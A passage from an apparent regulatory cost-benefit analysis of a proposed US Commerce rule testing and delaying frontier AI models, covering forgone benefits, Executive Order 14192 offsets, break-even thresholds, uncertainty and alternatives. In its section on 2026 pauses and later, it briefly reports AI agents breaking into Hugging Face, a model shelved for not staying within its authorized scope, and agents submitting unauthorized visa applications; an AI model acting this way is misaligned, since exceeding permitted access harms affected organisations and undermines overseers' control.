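When a rule delays a new model, users lose less than their whole surplus from it, because they still have the older models. Suppose 100 million people would pay up to $90 a month for the old model and $100 for the new one, and both are priced at $20 a month. Each person loses $10 of surplus for every month of delay, so a two-month delay costs users $2 billion in all. An opponent of the rule who counted the full $80 monthly surplus would put the loss at $16 billion, eight times the correct figure.

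### Whether AI has raised output

The survey measures what individuals would pay, so it misses most of what businesses gain. Productivity studies cover some of those business gains, and their results so far are mixed.

METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current models, but it is a good reason to distrust users' estimates of time saved. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the records showed almost no effect on earnings or hours.

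In more recent studies, AI has had much larger effects on activity than on results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

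An agency that counted lines of code as a benefit would overstate the cost of a delay. It would understate that cost if it treated flat profits as proof that AI has produced nothing, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit, and companies often need years to reorganize their work around a new technology. Commerce would have to forecast how much the models of 2029 will add, and past productivity studies can inform that forecast but not settle it.

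### What a two-month delay would forgo

Suppose the new models that developers release each year add $600 billion of surplus per year of use. If Commerce delayed each model's release by two months, people would lose a sixth of that, or $100 billion, which is fifty times the compliance cost. The loss would recur annually because developers would release new models each year.

The assumed gain of $600 billion from a single year's releases is generous. It is about six times what Collis and Brynjolfsson found for all generative AI in 2024, and about 2 percent of US gross domestic product. The assumption isn't absurd, because use has grown a great deal since 2024 and their figure leaves out businesses. But the productivity studies so far give no evidence of gains that large.

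The assumption that Commerce would hold every model matters even more. The next table relaxes it, then adds further changes cumulatively.

| Assumption | Calculation | Forgone benefits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce holds every new model for two months | $600 billion × 2/12 | $100 billion |
| It holds models that provide a tenth of the new surplus | × 0.1 | $10 billion |
| Users get 70 percent of the missing value from rival models | × 0.3 | $3 billion |
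| Buyers trust tested models more and use them more | − $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Testing prevents ordinary failures, such as data leaks | − $0.5 billion | $1 billion |

The tenth in the second row is a share of surplus, not of releases. Commerce would most likely delay the most capable models, which may also be the most useful, so delaying one release in ten could delay far more than a tenth of the surplus. The third row depends on competition. If one developer's model is late, its customers can switch to a rival, but they can't if the rule delays all the leading developers at once.

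Supporters of the rule would stress the last two rows. A hospital or bank may hesitate to use a model that no independent party has tested, and testing that persuades such buyers creates surplus. The $1.5 billion estimate is based on an increase of only a quarter of 1 percent in the $600 billion. Commerce would still need evidence that buyers behave this way, for example from companies that already require outside tests in their contracts.

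The yearly loss stays at $100 billion if a developer keeps training its next model while Commerce holds the last one, because each release is then only two months late. If each hold also delays the start of the next model, the delays accumulate and the loss grows. After five yearly models, each held for two months, developers would be ten months behind and the public would be losing $500 billion a year.

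Abandoning a product costs more than releasing it late. If a model would provide $12 billion of surplus a year, a two-month delay forfeits $2 billion, but abandoning it forfeits $12 billion for every year it is unavailable. Small companies near the computing threshold are the most likely to abandon a model because they can't spread $200 million of compliance costs over many customers.

The largest forgone benefits could be in medicine, as Jones's comparison of economic growth with longer lives suggests. If delaying a model makes a drug that saves 6,000 Americans a year arrive two months late, 1,000 more people die. That is as many deaths as in the lowest severity tier, and a loss of $14 billion. But a two-month delay to a model would rarely delay a drug by the full two months, because clinical trials take years regardless. Commerce would have to estimate how often the lack of the model would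 hold up the research.

### What the 2026 pauses can show

Developers held back some of their own models in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 but later shelved the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

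These pauses belong in the no-action baseline because no rule required them. If Commerce held a model for two months and its developer would have waited one of those months anyway, the rule would cause only one month of delay. That would halve the forgone benefits and also reduce the safety benefit of the hold.

The kind of delay also matters. A pause in training can push back every later model, while shelving a release leaves customers with the version they already have. People who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement.

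The pauses provide much less evidence about dollar costs. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of what its customers lost, and an outside economist would struggle to make one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, so a fall in the use of OpenAI's models that month could reflect the pause or competition from the new model. With usage records from several developers, Commerce could check how many customers switched to a rival and how many waited, and use the result to replace the invented 70 percent in the table.

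### Counting each loss once

An analysis can easily count the same harm twice, as a cost and as a lost benefit. If the subscriber would pay $100, canceling the product loses $95 of surplus, $80 for the subscriber and $15 for the developer. That $95 already accounts for the developer's $20 of lost revenue. Adding the revenue again would bring the total to $115, more than the product was worth to the subscriber.

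The same thing can happen with compliance spending. If developers recover their $2 billion by raising prices, customers bear the cost instead, but the cost is still $2 billion. The only additional cost would be the surplus lost by customers who stop buying at the higher price.

Commerce can subtract savings from avoided data leaks from the rule's costs, as in the table, or count them as benefits, but not both. If a delay helps a careless foreign developer catch up, the displacement factor already includes the extra risk of catastrophe, so Commerce should not count that risk again as a cost.

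### Ten repeals for each new rule

Executive Order 14192 limits new rules regardless of their net benefits. It requires ten repeals for each new rule and caps the total cost of an agency's new rules. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) explains how agencies should apply both requirements. Clark was OIRA's acting administrator at the time.

Under the guidance, the ten repeals can be small. Withdrawing a guidance document or shortening a form counts if it saves any money, and an agency can count extra repeals toward later years. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 new regulatory actions in fiscal year 2025. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules.

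Outside groups that count more narrowly find lower ratios. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), from a center-right think tank, found 70 deregulatory rules and 11 regulatory ones between October 2025 and early July 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted only recently completed rules with large economic effects and found 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory. The institute, which favors deregulation, concluded that the administration had not yet demonstrated the full ten-for-one accounting. The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026) reported that a White House official expected the government to meet the goal in 2026.

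Commerce could probably find ten rules to repeal. It completed nine deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025, and the American Action Forum counted 64 in the department's 2026 plans. OIRA has also tried to speed up such actions with an October 2025 memorandum on streamlining their review, described in Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025).

### The cap on total costs

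The cap would be much harder to meet. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* treats a rule as permanent unless the agency gives a specific and credible reason not to, and converts its yearly cost *C* into a present value at a 7 percent discount rate:

present value = *C* / 0.07

A rule costing $200 million a year therefore counts as $2.9 billion, and the example rule, at $2 billion a year, counts as $28.6 billion. OIRA also discounts costs to 2024, so if the example rule starts in 2029, its charge against the cap falls to $28.6 billion / 1.07⁵, or about $20.4 billion before any inflation adjustment.

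OIRA recorded no savings from Commerce's nine deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025. Only the Treasury and Homeland Security departments recorded savings of more than $20.4 billion that year. Commerce could ask the OMB director for another agency's savings, but Clark wanted agencies to make such requests in writing before submitting a rule for review.

Since fiscal year 2026, the director has been supposed to give each agency a yearly cost allowance, which can permit an increase or require a reduction. In its *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, OIRA promised the 2026 allowances "in the future". It does not appear to have published one for Commerce for fiscal year 2026 or for 2027, which began in October 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much room the department has to add costs.

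The government as a whole may have less room for new costs than its total savings would imply. OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projected $1.5 trillion in savings for fiscal year 2026. The American Action Forum counted $1.1 trillion by early July, but almost all of it came from EPA's repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and of the vehicle standards based on that finding. All other rules combined saved about $18 billion on net, less than the example rule's charge.

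Expensive rules still get through. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) reports that EPA's 2026 rule on renewable fuels was the costliest under the order when it came out, and puts the cost of that year's four regulatory rules at $41.6 billion. The cap seems to work more as a way for the White House to choose which costly rules go ahead than as a ban.

Forgone benefits could make the charge far larger. When a rule gives people new things to buy or make, Clark tells agencies to count the added consumer and producer surplus as a saving. He doesn't say how to treat surplus lost to a new rule, but OIRA could reasonably count it as a cost, since the guidance generally follows Circular A-4's methods. If it did, forgone benefits of $3 billion a year would add $31 billion to the charge, and $100 billion a year would add about $1 trillion, nearly as much as all the savings in the forum's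 count.

### Why a rule with large net benefits could stall

Benefits do not count toward the cap. Clark says that agencies must still weigh them under Executive Order 12866, so Commerce could show that its rule's benefits far exceed its costs and still lack the savings to offset those costs. A rule that cost $2 billion a year and prevented $50 billion of expected harm would count the same against the cap as a rule that cost $2 billion a year and prevented none.

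The offsets can also do harm. If Commerce repealed an old rule that cost companies $2 billion a year but prevented $10 billion a year of damage, it would get credit for $2 billion in savings even though the repeal left the public $8 billion a year worse off. Liberal groups similarly argue that the administration's totals do not fully account for the benefits of the repealed rules, The Straits Times reports.

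Commerce could not shrink the charge much by reclassifying items. Under the guidance, a saving that agencies have traditionally counted as a benefit, such as lower medical bills after a safety rule, stays a benefit and does not reduce the rule's cost. The savings from avoided data leaks might well fall under this principle. Commerce also could not leave out the cost of the audits on the grounds that Congress had ordered them. For a rule that carries out a new statute, Clark makes the pre-statute baseline primary, so the charge includes the cost of what the statute itself requires.

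A statutory deadline would help more. If Congress requires a rule by a certain date, as the FRONTIER Act would for three rulemakings, Commerce may issue it on time and find the offsets as soon as practicable afterward. This flexibility may not extend to provisions that Congress left to the agency's discretion. If the statute required testing and audits but merely permitted Commerce to delay releases, Commerce might have to find offsets for a delay provision before issuing it. Emergency rules can also get extra time, and rules issued for national security reasons can be exempt from the order.

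The director of OMB can also approve spending above the allowance, so in practice the White House would decide. A new president takes office in January 2029, about when the example rule would be ready, and could revoke the order on the first day. President Biden revoked the order's predecessor, Executive Order 13771, on his first day in 2021. That order had required two repeals for each new rule.

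## Combining the estimates: break-even and uncertainty analysis

Commerce has estimated the cost of its rule and a dollar value for each kind of disaster, but it has only a rough idea of how much the rule would lower the risk. An agency in this position can use break-even analysis, which Circular A-4 also calls threshold analysis, to calculate how small an unquantified benefit could be, or how large an unquantified cost, before the rule would no longer be worth adopting.

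Break-even analysis suits catastrophes fairly well. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), which was revoked on President Trump's orders, explains that an agency able to estimate the harm from a catastrophe, but not the change in its probability, can calculate how much the rule would have to lower that probability to break even. The 2003 version lacks this example, but an agency can do the same calculation under it.

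### Thresholds for the example rule

To break even, the rule must reduce the yearly probability of the catastrophe by the rule's yearly cost divided by the loss from the catastrophe. The table shows the required reduction first for the $2 billion compliance cost, then for $102 billion, which also includes the benefits forgone if Commerce holds every new model for two months.

| Tier, taken alone | Loss | Reduction needed at $2 billion | Reduction needed at $102 billion |
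|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 US deaths | $14 billion | 14% | Impossible |
| 1 million US deaths | $14 trillion | 0.014% | 0.73% |
| Human extinction | $4.8 quadrillion | 0.4 in a million | 21 in a million |

Lowering the annual probability of a 1,000-death disaster by 14 percentage points would prevent one such disaster every seven years, on average. At the higher cost, the rule would have to prevent about seven a year to break even. This is impossible under the same measure, because even the largest possible reduction, 100 percentage points, would prevent only one a year.

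Each row assumes that the rule prevents no other kind of harm. In practice Commerce would add the benefits together, so a rule would also break even if it achieved half the risk reduction needed for a million-death disaster and half the risk reduction needed for extinction. Commerce would only have to avoid counting an extinction a second time as a million-death disaster.

The example rule's reductions in the yearly probability of extinction, 1.9 in a million at the lower baseline and 15 in a million at the higher one, are worth about $9 billion and $72 billion a year. Both easily cover the compliance cost, and neither covers $102 billion. The smaller estimates of forgone benefits give a less uniform picture:

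| Forgone benefits | Total cost | Reduction needed | Lower baseline (1.9) | Higher baseline (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 0.4 in a million | Passes | Passes |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | 0.6 in a million | Passes | Passes |
| $10 billion | $12 billion | 2.5 in a million | Fails | Passes |
| $100 billion | $102 billion | 21 in a million | Fails | Fails |

The rule breaks even when forgone benefits reach about $7 billion at the lower baseline and $70 billion at the higher one. If a year's new models provide $600 billion of surplus, Commerce could delay all of them by about four days at the lower baseline, or six weeks at the higher one, before the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. The result therefore depends far more on how Commerce uses its power to delay releases than on what developers pay their auditors.

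The rule fails narrowly in some cases. With the Department of Health and Human Services' highest value of a statistical life, $21.5 million, the reduction needed at $102 billion falls to 14 in a million, and the rule just passes at the higher baseline. It would also pass at that baseline if the required measures removed 15 percent of the risk instead of 10. At the lower baseline, with the usual $14 million per death, even removing all the risk from compliant developers would lower the probability by only 19 in a million.

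None of this is evidence that the rule works. A fall of 0.4 in a million in the yearly probability of extinction is less than 1 percent of the lower baseline, and no experiment could detect it. Supporters could claim that almost any rule meets such a low threshold, and opponents could use the same arithmetic to claim that a rule does $2 billion of harm a year by raising the probability by the same amount. If the example rule drove enough business abroad to raise the risk from uncovered developers by 20 percent, it would do about $6 billion of harm a year at the lower baseline, on top of its costs. Commerce would need evidence on whether the rule raises or lowers the risk before it could use the threshold.

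### How Homeland Security used the method

The Department of Homeland Security has had a similar problem with terrorism, since it often can't say how many attacks a security rule will prevent. One of its rules required travelers entering by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere to show a passport or similar document. In a RAND working paper, *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) found the data and methods inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of that rule and instead used a break-even analysis built on a model of terrorism risk.

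The model estimated the expected yearly loss from terrorism. Dividing the rule's cost by that loss gave the share of the risk that the rule had to remove to break even. In a version published in *Risk Analysis* in 2008, the two researchers estimated the loss at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties. The border rule would then have to remove between 7 and 13 percent of the risk. If the true risk were half as large, the required share would double.

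Commerce could usefully copy this step. In the example, the expected US loss from extinction is about $240 billion a year at the lower baseline and $1.9 trillion at the higher one. To cover a cost of $2 billion, the rule would have to remove 0.8 percent of the risk at the lower baseline or 0.1 percent at the higher one. To cover $102 billion, it would have to remove 43 percent at the lower baseline or 5.4 percent at the higher one. An expert on safeguards can give a sensible opinion on whether testing and audits remove 5 percent of a risk, but probably not on whether they reduce its probability by 21 in a million.

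Homeland Security's Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also used break-even analysis for a proposed security program for large aircraft, because it lacked data on the risk of an attack and on what people would pay to reduce it. TSA calculated break-even thresholds for four attack scenarios. A Mercatus Center review gave the analysis four points out of five for its handling of uncertainty but zero for evidence that the program would work. It gave the zero because TSA had described earlier aircraft rules without showing that they had worked. The reviewers added that nobody can measure how many attacks a program averts.

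Critics object that break-even analysis leaves readers to guess whether a rule meets the threshold. In a 2014 article, the legal scholar Daniel Farber described an "uneasy case" for the method. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, was more favorable but thought the method most useful when an agency can put an upper or lower limit on the missing benefit. OMB cited both in 2023 and told agencies not to imply that they know whether net benefits are positive when they can't know.

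A break-even estimate is sometimes enough to compare measures without a precise forecast of the risk. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, by Stewart and Mueller, calculates how often terrorists would have to attempt a repeat of September 11, in a way that would otherwise succeed, for three measures to be worth their cost. For extra barriers at cockpit doors, which cost $13.5 million a year, the break-even rate is one such attempt every 200 years. For arming and training pilots, it is one every 50 years. For federal air marshals, who cost about $1.2 billion a year, it is more than two every year. The barriers therefore have a much better case than the marshals.

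An AI rule that cost only $2 billion would have a break-even threshold well below both of the example's estimates for extinction. If the rule also delayed many useful models, the threshold could lie between the two estimates, and readers would have to guess whether the rule breaks even.

### Distributions and simulation

For a rule with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, Circular A-4 also calls for a formal uncertainty analysis. When OIRA proposed this in 2003, Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* called the threshold "seemingly arbitrary" and said OIRA had not explained it. The 2023 revision kept the $1 billion figure but asked for the analysis only "when feasible and appropriate". The reinstated text has no such qualifier, but it lets an agency present separate scenarios without probabilities when scientific uncertainty is too great.

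Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty in a rule's net benefit by simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, based on data or experts' estimates. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. If more capable models are both more dangerous and more useful, the computer should tend to draw high baseline probabilities together with high forgone benefits. The agency reports the average net benefit, the range, and the share of draws in which the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

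A small version can be done by hand. Suppose the two baseline probabilities of extinction are equally likely, as are total costs for the rule of $3 billion, $12 billion and $102 billion. The effectiveness of the required measures has a 50 percent chance of being 0.1, a 25 percent chance of being 0.02 and a 25 percent chance of being 0.3. The other inputs keep their values from the example.

| Baseline probability | Effectiveness | Chance | Yearly benefit | Costs covered |
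|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.02 | 12.5% | $1.8 billion | None |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 | 25% | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.3 | 12.5% | $27 billion | $3 billion or $12 billion |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.02 | 12.5% | $14 billion | $3 billion or $12 billion |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.1 | 25% | $72 billion | $3 billion or $12 billion |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.3 | 12.5% | $216 billion | All three |

The rule's average benefit is about $53 billion and its average cost is $39 billion, for an average net benefit of $14 billion. But the benefit covers the cost in only 54 percent of cases, and half the time the benefit is $14 billion or less. The case in the last row has a one in eight chance of occurring and accounts for about half the average benefit.

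The result depends on the weights, which are invented. If Commerce gave the higher baseline a 25 percent chance instead of 50, the average benefit would fall to about $32 billion and the rule would have an average net cost of $7 billion a year. Choosing the weights means judging whether to believe AI experts or superforecasters, and past accuracy gives little reason to favor either group. An agency has to make that judgment before it runs a simulation, however many draws it uses.

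### When extinction supplies nearly all the benefit

The calculation above counts only extinction. Suppose that the yearly chance of a 1,000-death disaster is 1 in 20 and that of a million-death disaster is 1 in 2,000, both invented figures, and that the rule removes 3.8 percent of each risk. Reducing the first risk is then worth about $26 million a year, and reducing the second about $265 million. At the lower baseline, reducing extinction risk adds $9 billion, or 97 percent of the total. Without the extinction benefit, the rule's benefits are about $290 million, far below its $2 billion compliance cost.

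Commerce should report the result both with and without extinction, because an official could not tell from the total alone how much depends on that one estimate. If the rule passed only with extinction included, the official would know to question the evidence on extinction. For the million-death tier alone to justify the $2 billion, its baseline probability would have to be about 1 in 265 a year.

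An extreme outcome can also make a simulation unreliable. Suppose an analyst simulates 10,000 separate years and randomly draws whether the rule prevents an extinction in each. At 1.9 chances in a million, about 98 percent of such simulations would contain no prevented extinction, and the rule would look worthless. A simulation that contained one would show an average benefit of $476 billion a year. The correct figure is $9 billion, and the analyst would need tens of millions of simulated years to get reliably close to it. Multiplying the probability by the loss in every draw, as in the table, is much better.

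### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes could make cost-benefit analysis unworkable. His argument concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins illustrates them with American stock prices. The largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was about 50 percent. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest expected rise would be about 16 percent.

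Weitzman's example was climate change. Scientists gave a 90 percent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between two and five degrees, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more. Warming above six degrees is very unlikely if the distribution is a bell curve, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 percent. Few observations of extreme warming exist, so it is hard to tell which distribution is right.

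A fat tail can make the expected value of a dollar saved for bad times infinite, under the standard assumption that a dollar matters more to poorer people. Suppose each halving of people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, as a utility curvature of 2 implies. If each further halving is an eighth as likely as the one before, it adds half as much to the expected value, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Society should then give up almost everything it has to insure against the worst cases, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

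Other economists replied that the infinite result comes from the theorem's assumptions. William Nordhaus argued in 2011 that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck pointed out that once economists cap that value, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Phillips-Robins agrees that the loss can't be infinite, since human extinction sets a limit and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But he notes that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

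The example sets such a limit by valuing the loss from extinction at $4.8 quadrillion. The result is finite but still very sensitive to the limit. If the limit were Posner's $600 trillion for the loss of humanity, the rule would need to lower the yearly probability by 3.3 in a million to cover its compliance cost, and it would not break even at the lower baseline.

A milder form of Weitzman's point also applies. Even if Commerce avoids infinities, the least understood outcome could still dominate the analysis. Extinction would kill 340 times as many Americans as the million-death disaster, so it contributes more to the expected loss unless it is at least 340 times less likely. In the invented figures above, it is only ten times less likely.

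### Whether deep uncertainty rules out numbers

Some scholars would say Commerce should not assign these probabilities at all. Under what they call deep uncertainty, people lack the evidence to give even a rough probability. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some questions there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply this to pandemics, nuclear war and conquest by robots, and think people can discuss them only through stories. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could be pressed into giving the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the answer.

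*Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, calls such cases a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis. It concedes that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes, but argues that the field has moved well beyond OMB's "vague guidance" of 2003.

Phillips-Robins thinks deep uncertainty makes no sense as a guide for policymakers, because they can't avoid choosing. A person at a crosswalk either crosses or waits, and each choice reflects some view of the danger. Similarly, an official who declines to regulate AI is betting that the rule would cost more than the harm it prevents. Phillips-Robins also cites the Dutch book argument that people whose bets violate the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

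This reply is persuasive about the need to choose, but it proves less than Phillips-Robins suggests. If Commerce rejects the example rule at a total cost of $12 billion, it acts as if the rule lowers the yearly probability of extinction by less than 2.5 in a million, but it doesn't commit itself to any particular figure below that, such as 1.9. A break-even comparison requires only a judgment about whether the reduction is above or below the threshold, and someone who distrusts precise probabilities may still have a view on that.

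Suppose an official accepts that the reduction lies between 1.9 and 15 in a million but will not say which part of that range is more likely. The rule passes at every point in the range if it costs $3 billion and fails at every point if it costs $102 billion. The official is unable to decide only if the cost is somewhere in between, such as $12 billion. Narrowing the range of costs could therefore settle whether the rule passes, even if the dispute about probability remains unresolved.

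The usual alternative to numerical estimates is the precautionary principle. In one version, the decision maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins objects that regulators would then have to reject a heart drug expected to save thousands of lives because of a 0.001 percent chance that trials had missed a serious danger. The principle doesn't help with AI either, because extinction is possible with or without the rule. Delaying a model could also prevent a cure or help a careless foreign developer. Supporters can limit the principle to plausible dangers, but deciding which dangers are plausible requires at least a rough probability.

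Phillips-Robins still doesn't want agencies to rely on the numbers alone. If a loss is large enough, reducing a tiny and poorly supported probability of it can count for more than a program that will almost certainly save thousands of people. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Ignoring small probabilities doesn't easily solve it, because one can start from a nearly certain benefit and repeatedly accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger one. Each trade looks reasonable, but after enough of them one has given up the nearly certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

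His main answer is to give less weight to surprising estimates when they are also imprecise. Suppose, for illustration, that safety requirements in other industries typically remove 2 percent of a risk, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Commerce estimates that its measures remove 10 percent, with a standard error of 6 points. The standard formula for combining the two gives Commerce's estimate a weight of 2² / (2² + 6²), or one-tenth, so the combined estimate of effectiveness is 2.8 percent. At the lower baseline, the yearly benefit drops from $9 billion to about $2.5 billion, still slightly more than the compliance cost.

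Commerce would also need to explain in writing, without relying on the multiplication, how the rule would prevent a disaster. The explanation could describe how a dangerous model might reach the public under existing laws, which test would reveal the danger, and what the developer would then have to do. The unauthorized access by AI agents in 2026 would help show that part of this account is realistic. If Commerce could not provide such an explanation, a large expected benefit should count for little.

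### Proposals to amend the circular

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published two sets of proposals for adding catastrophic risk to the guidance. Phillips-Robins's proposed 2022 amendment would have agencies quantify such risks as far as possible, allow for fat tails, and add a qualitative justification whenever the result relies on very small probabilities of very large losses. He also proposed an executive order requiring each relevant agency to send OIRA a yearly plan listing the catastrophic risks in its field, expert estimates of their probability, and ways to reduce them.

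Winter and colleagues responded to the 2023 draft of Circular A-4 by asking OMB to state clearly that agencies should count catastrophic effects even when these are very unlikely. They also wanted more guidance on what to do when experts disagree about which model of the world is right. One method they mention is to trace in detail how a particular disaster could unfold, without first assigning a probability to every possible disaster. They also wanted the White House to give its fullest review to rules that affect catastrophic risk, even low-cost ones, since a low-cost rule could also raise the risk.

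OMB adopted little of this. The final 2023 text kept a footnote on catastrophes and future generations but set no minimum time frame, and it left most of the advice on competing models in another footnote. OMB did tell agencies not to omit an effect merely because its estimate is highly uncertain, but it urged particular care with speculative effects.

The 2023 revision offered more on risk aversion, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. The 2003 circular tells agencies to assume in general that society is neutral toward risk, and to explain any other assumption. The revision asked them to account for risk aversion where practicable, and it provided a formula. If a person has a probability *p* of being left with a share *α* of their income, the gamble is worth the same to them as keeping this share for certain:

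[*p* × *α*^(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)]^(1/(1 − *ε*))

OMB's default for *ε*, the curvature of utility, was 1.4. At that value, people facing a 1 percent chance of losing half their income would lose 0.5 percent on average but pay about 0.8 percent to avoid the risk. If they could instead lose 99 percent of their income, the average loss would be about 1 percent and they would pay 12 percent. As the possible loss approaches all of their income, so does the amount they would pay, even though the chance of the loss is still 1 percent. This is the same problem Weitzman identified.

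Commerce could use this formula for economic damage from a catastrophe, but it should be wary of adding the same premium to the value of a statistical life. OMB warned that people judge small chances of large losses poorly and that it is hard to find out what they would pay to avoid an unprecedented danger.

For irreversible harm, the revision pointed agencies to real options analysis, which values the chance to learn more before making an irreversible choice. The 2003 version also includes this idea, mostly as a possible reason to wait before regulating, though it tells agencies to weigh the harm that waiting may cause. In 2023, OMB added that delay may be especially costly when the harm is irreversible. Winter and colleagues found the draft's guidance on this inadequate and gave the release of model weights as an example of a step that may be irreversible.

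Suppose the example rule costs $12 billion a year and prevents either $27 billion or $1.8 billion of harm a year, with equal probability, and that a one-year study would show which. Adopting the rule now has an average net benefit of $2.4 billion in the first year. If Commerce can repeal the rule cheaply after a bad result, it should adopt the rule now and study the effects while it is in force. But if developers must also spend money up front that they can't recover, waiting for the study gives up the $2.4 billion but avoids a 50% chance of wasting that spending, so waiting is better once the spending exceeds about $4.8 billion.

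## Comparing the rule with its alternatives

Even if the example rule is worth its cost, a different rule might do more good for less money. Circular A-4 tells agencies to compare realistic alternatives, generally including at least one stricter and one looser than the option they prefer, and to estimate the extra costs and benefits of moving from each alternative to the next. Agencies must also consider not regulating at all, as OMB explains in a primer on the circular.

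A looser version of the example rule would keep the testing, audits, security and reporting but drop Commerce's power to delay releases. A stricter version would replace that power with licensing, so that no developer could release a covered model until Commerce approved it.

Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Alternatives* faults a federal analysis of crane and derrick safety for dismissing alternatives without evidence and not checking whether states already dealt with the problem. The center prefers EPA's 2008 analysis of runoff from construction sites, in which EPA estimated how much each alternative would save on dredging sediment and treating drinking water. Commerce could likewise estimate how many dangerous models each option would catch before trying to put a dollar value on catching them.

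### The kinds of alternative in the circular

The circular lists several ways a rule could differ from the agency's first choice. The table gives a frontier AI version of each.

| Kind of alternative | Frontier AI version |
|---|---|
| Disclosure instead of requirements | Developers publish their test results, but Commerce sets no minimum |
| Performance standards instead of design standards | Commerce limits how often a model may help with a fixed set of dangerous requests, instead of requiring a particular filter |
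| Market-based measures | Developers pay for the harm they cause, carry insurance, or pay a fee on large training runs |
| Different thresholds or company sizes | The rule covers models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁶ |
| Different dates | The largest developers comply in 2029 and the others in 2031 |
| Different enforcement | Government examiners replace private auditors |
| State action | Commerce leaves the problem to California, New York and Illinois |

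Circular A-4 generally favors performance standards because they let companies look for the cheapest way to comply. But such a standard works only if its test scores predict harm, and nobody yet knows which scores do. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay on AI systems that help build their successors, opposes imposing safety standards for now, partly because its author doubts that policymakers could design them.

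Commerce could not adopt every alternative itself. For example, only Congress or the states could rewrite the law on liability for AI harm. Under the circular, an agency should still identify legal limits that rule out a better option and estimate what those limits cost the public, so the comparison should include changes to liability law.

### Six options

Proposals made in 2026 range from incident reporting to a halt in development. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The task force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations.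 *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that at its first meeting the task force put an official, Emil Michael, in charge of setting up reporting mechanisms.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes much further. Under the plan, the government itself would set minimum safety standards, test models and inspect developers, and developers would report how far AI systems are taking over AI research.

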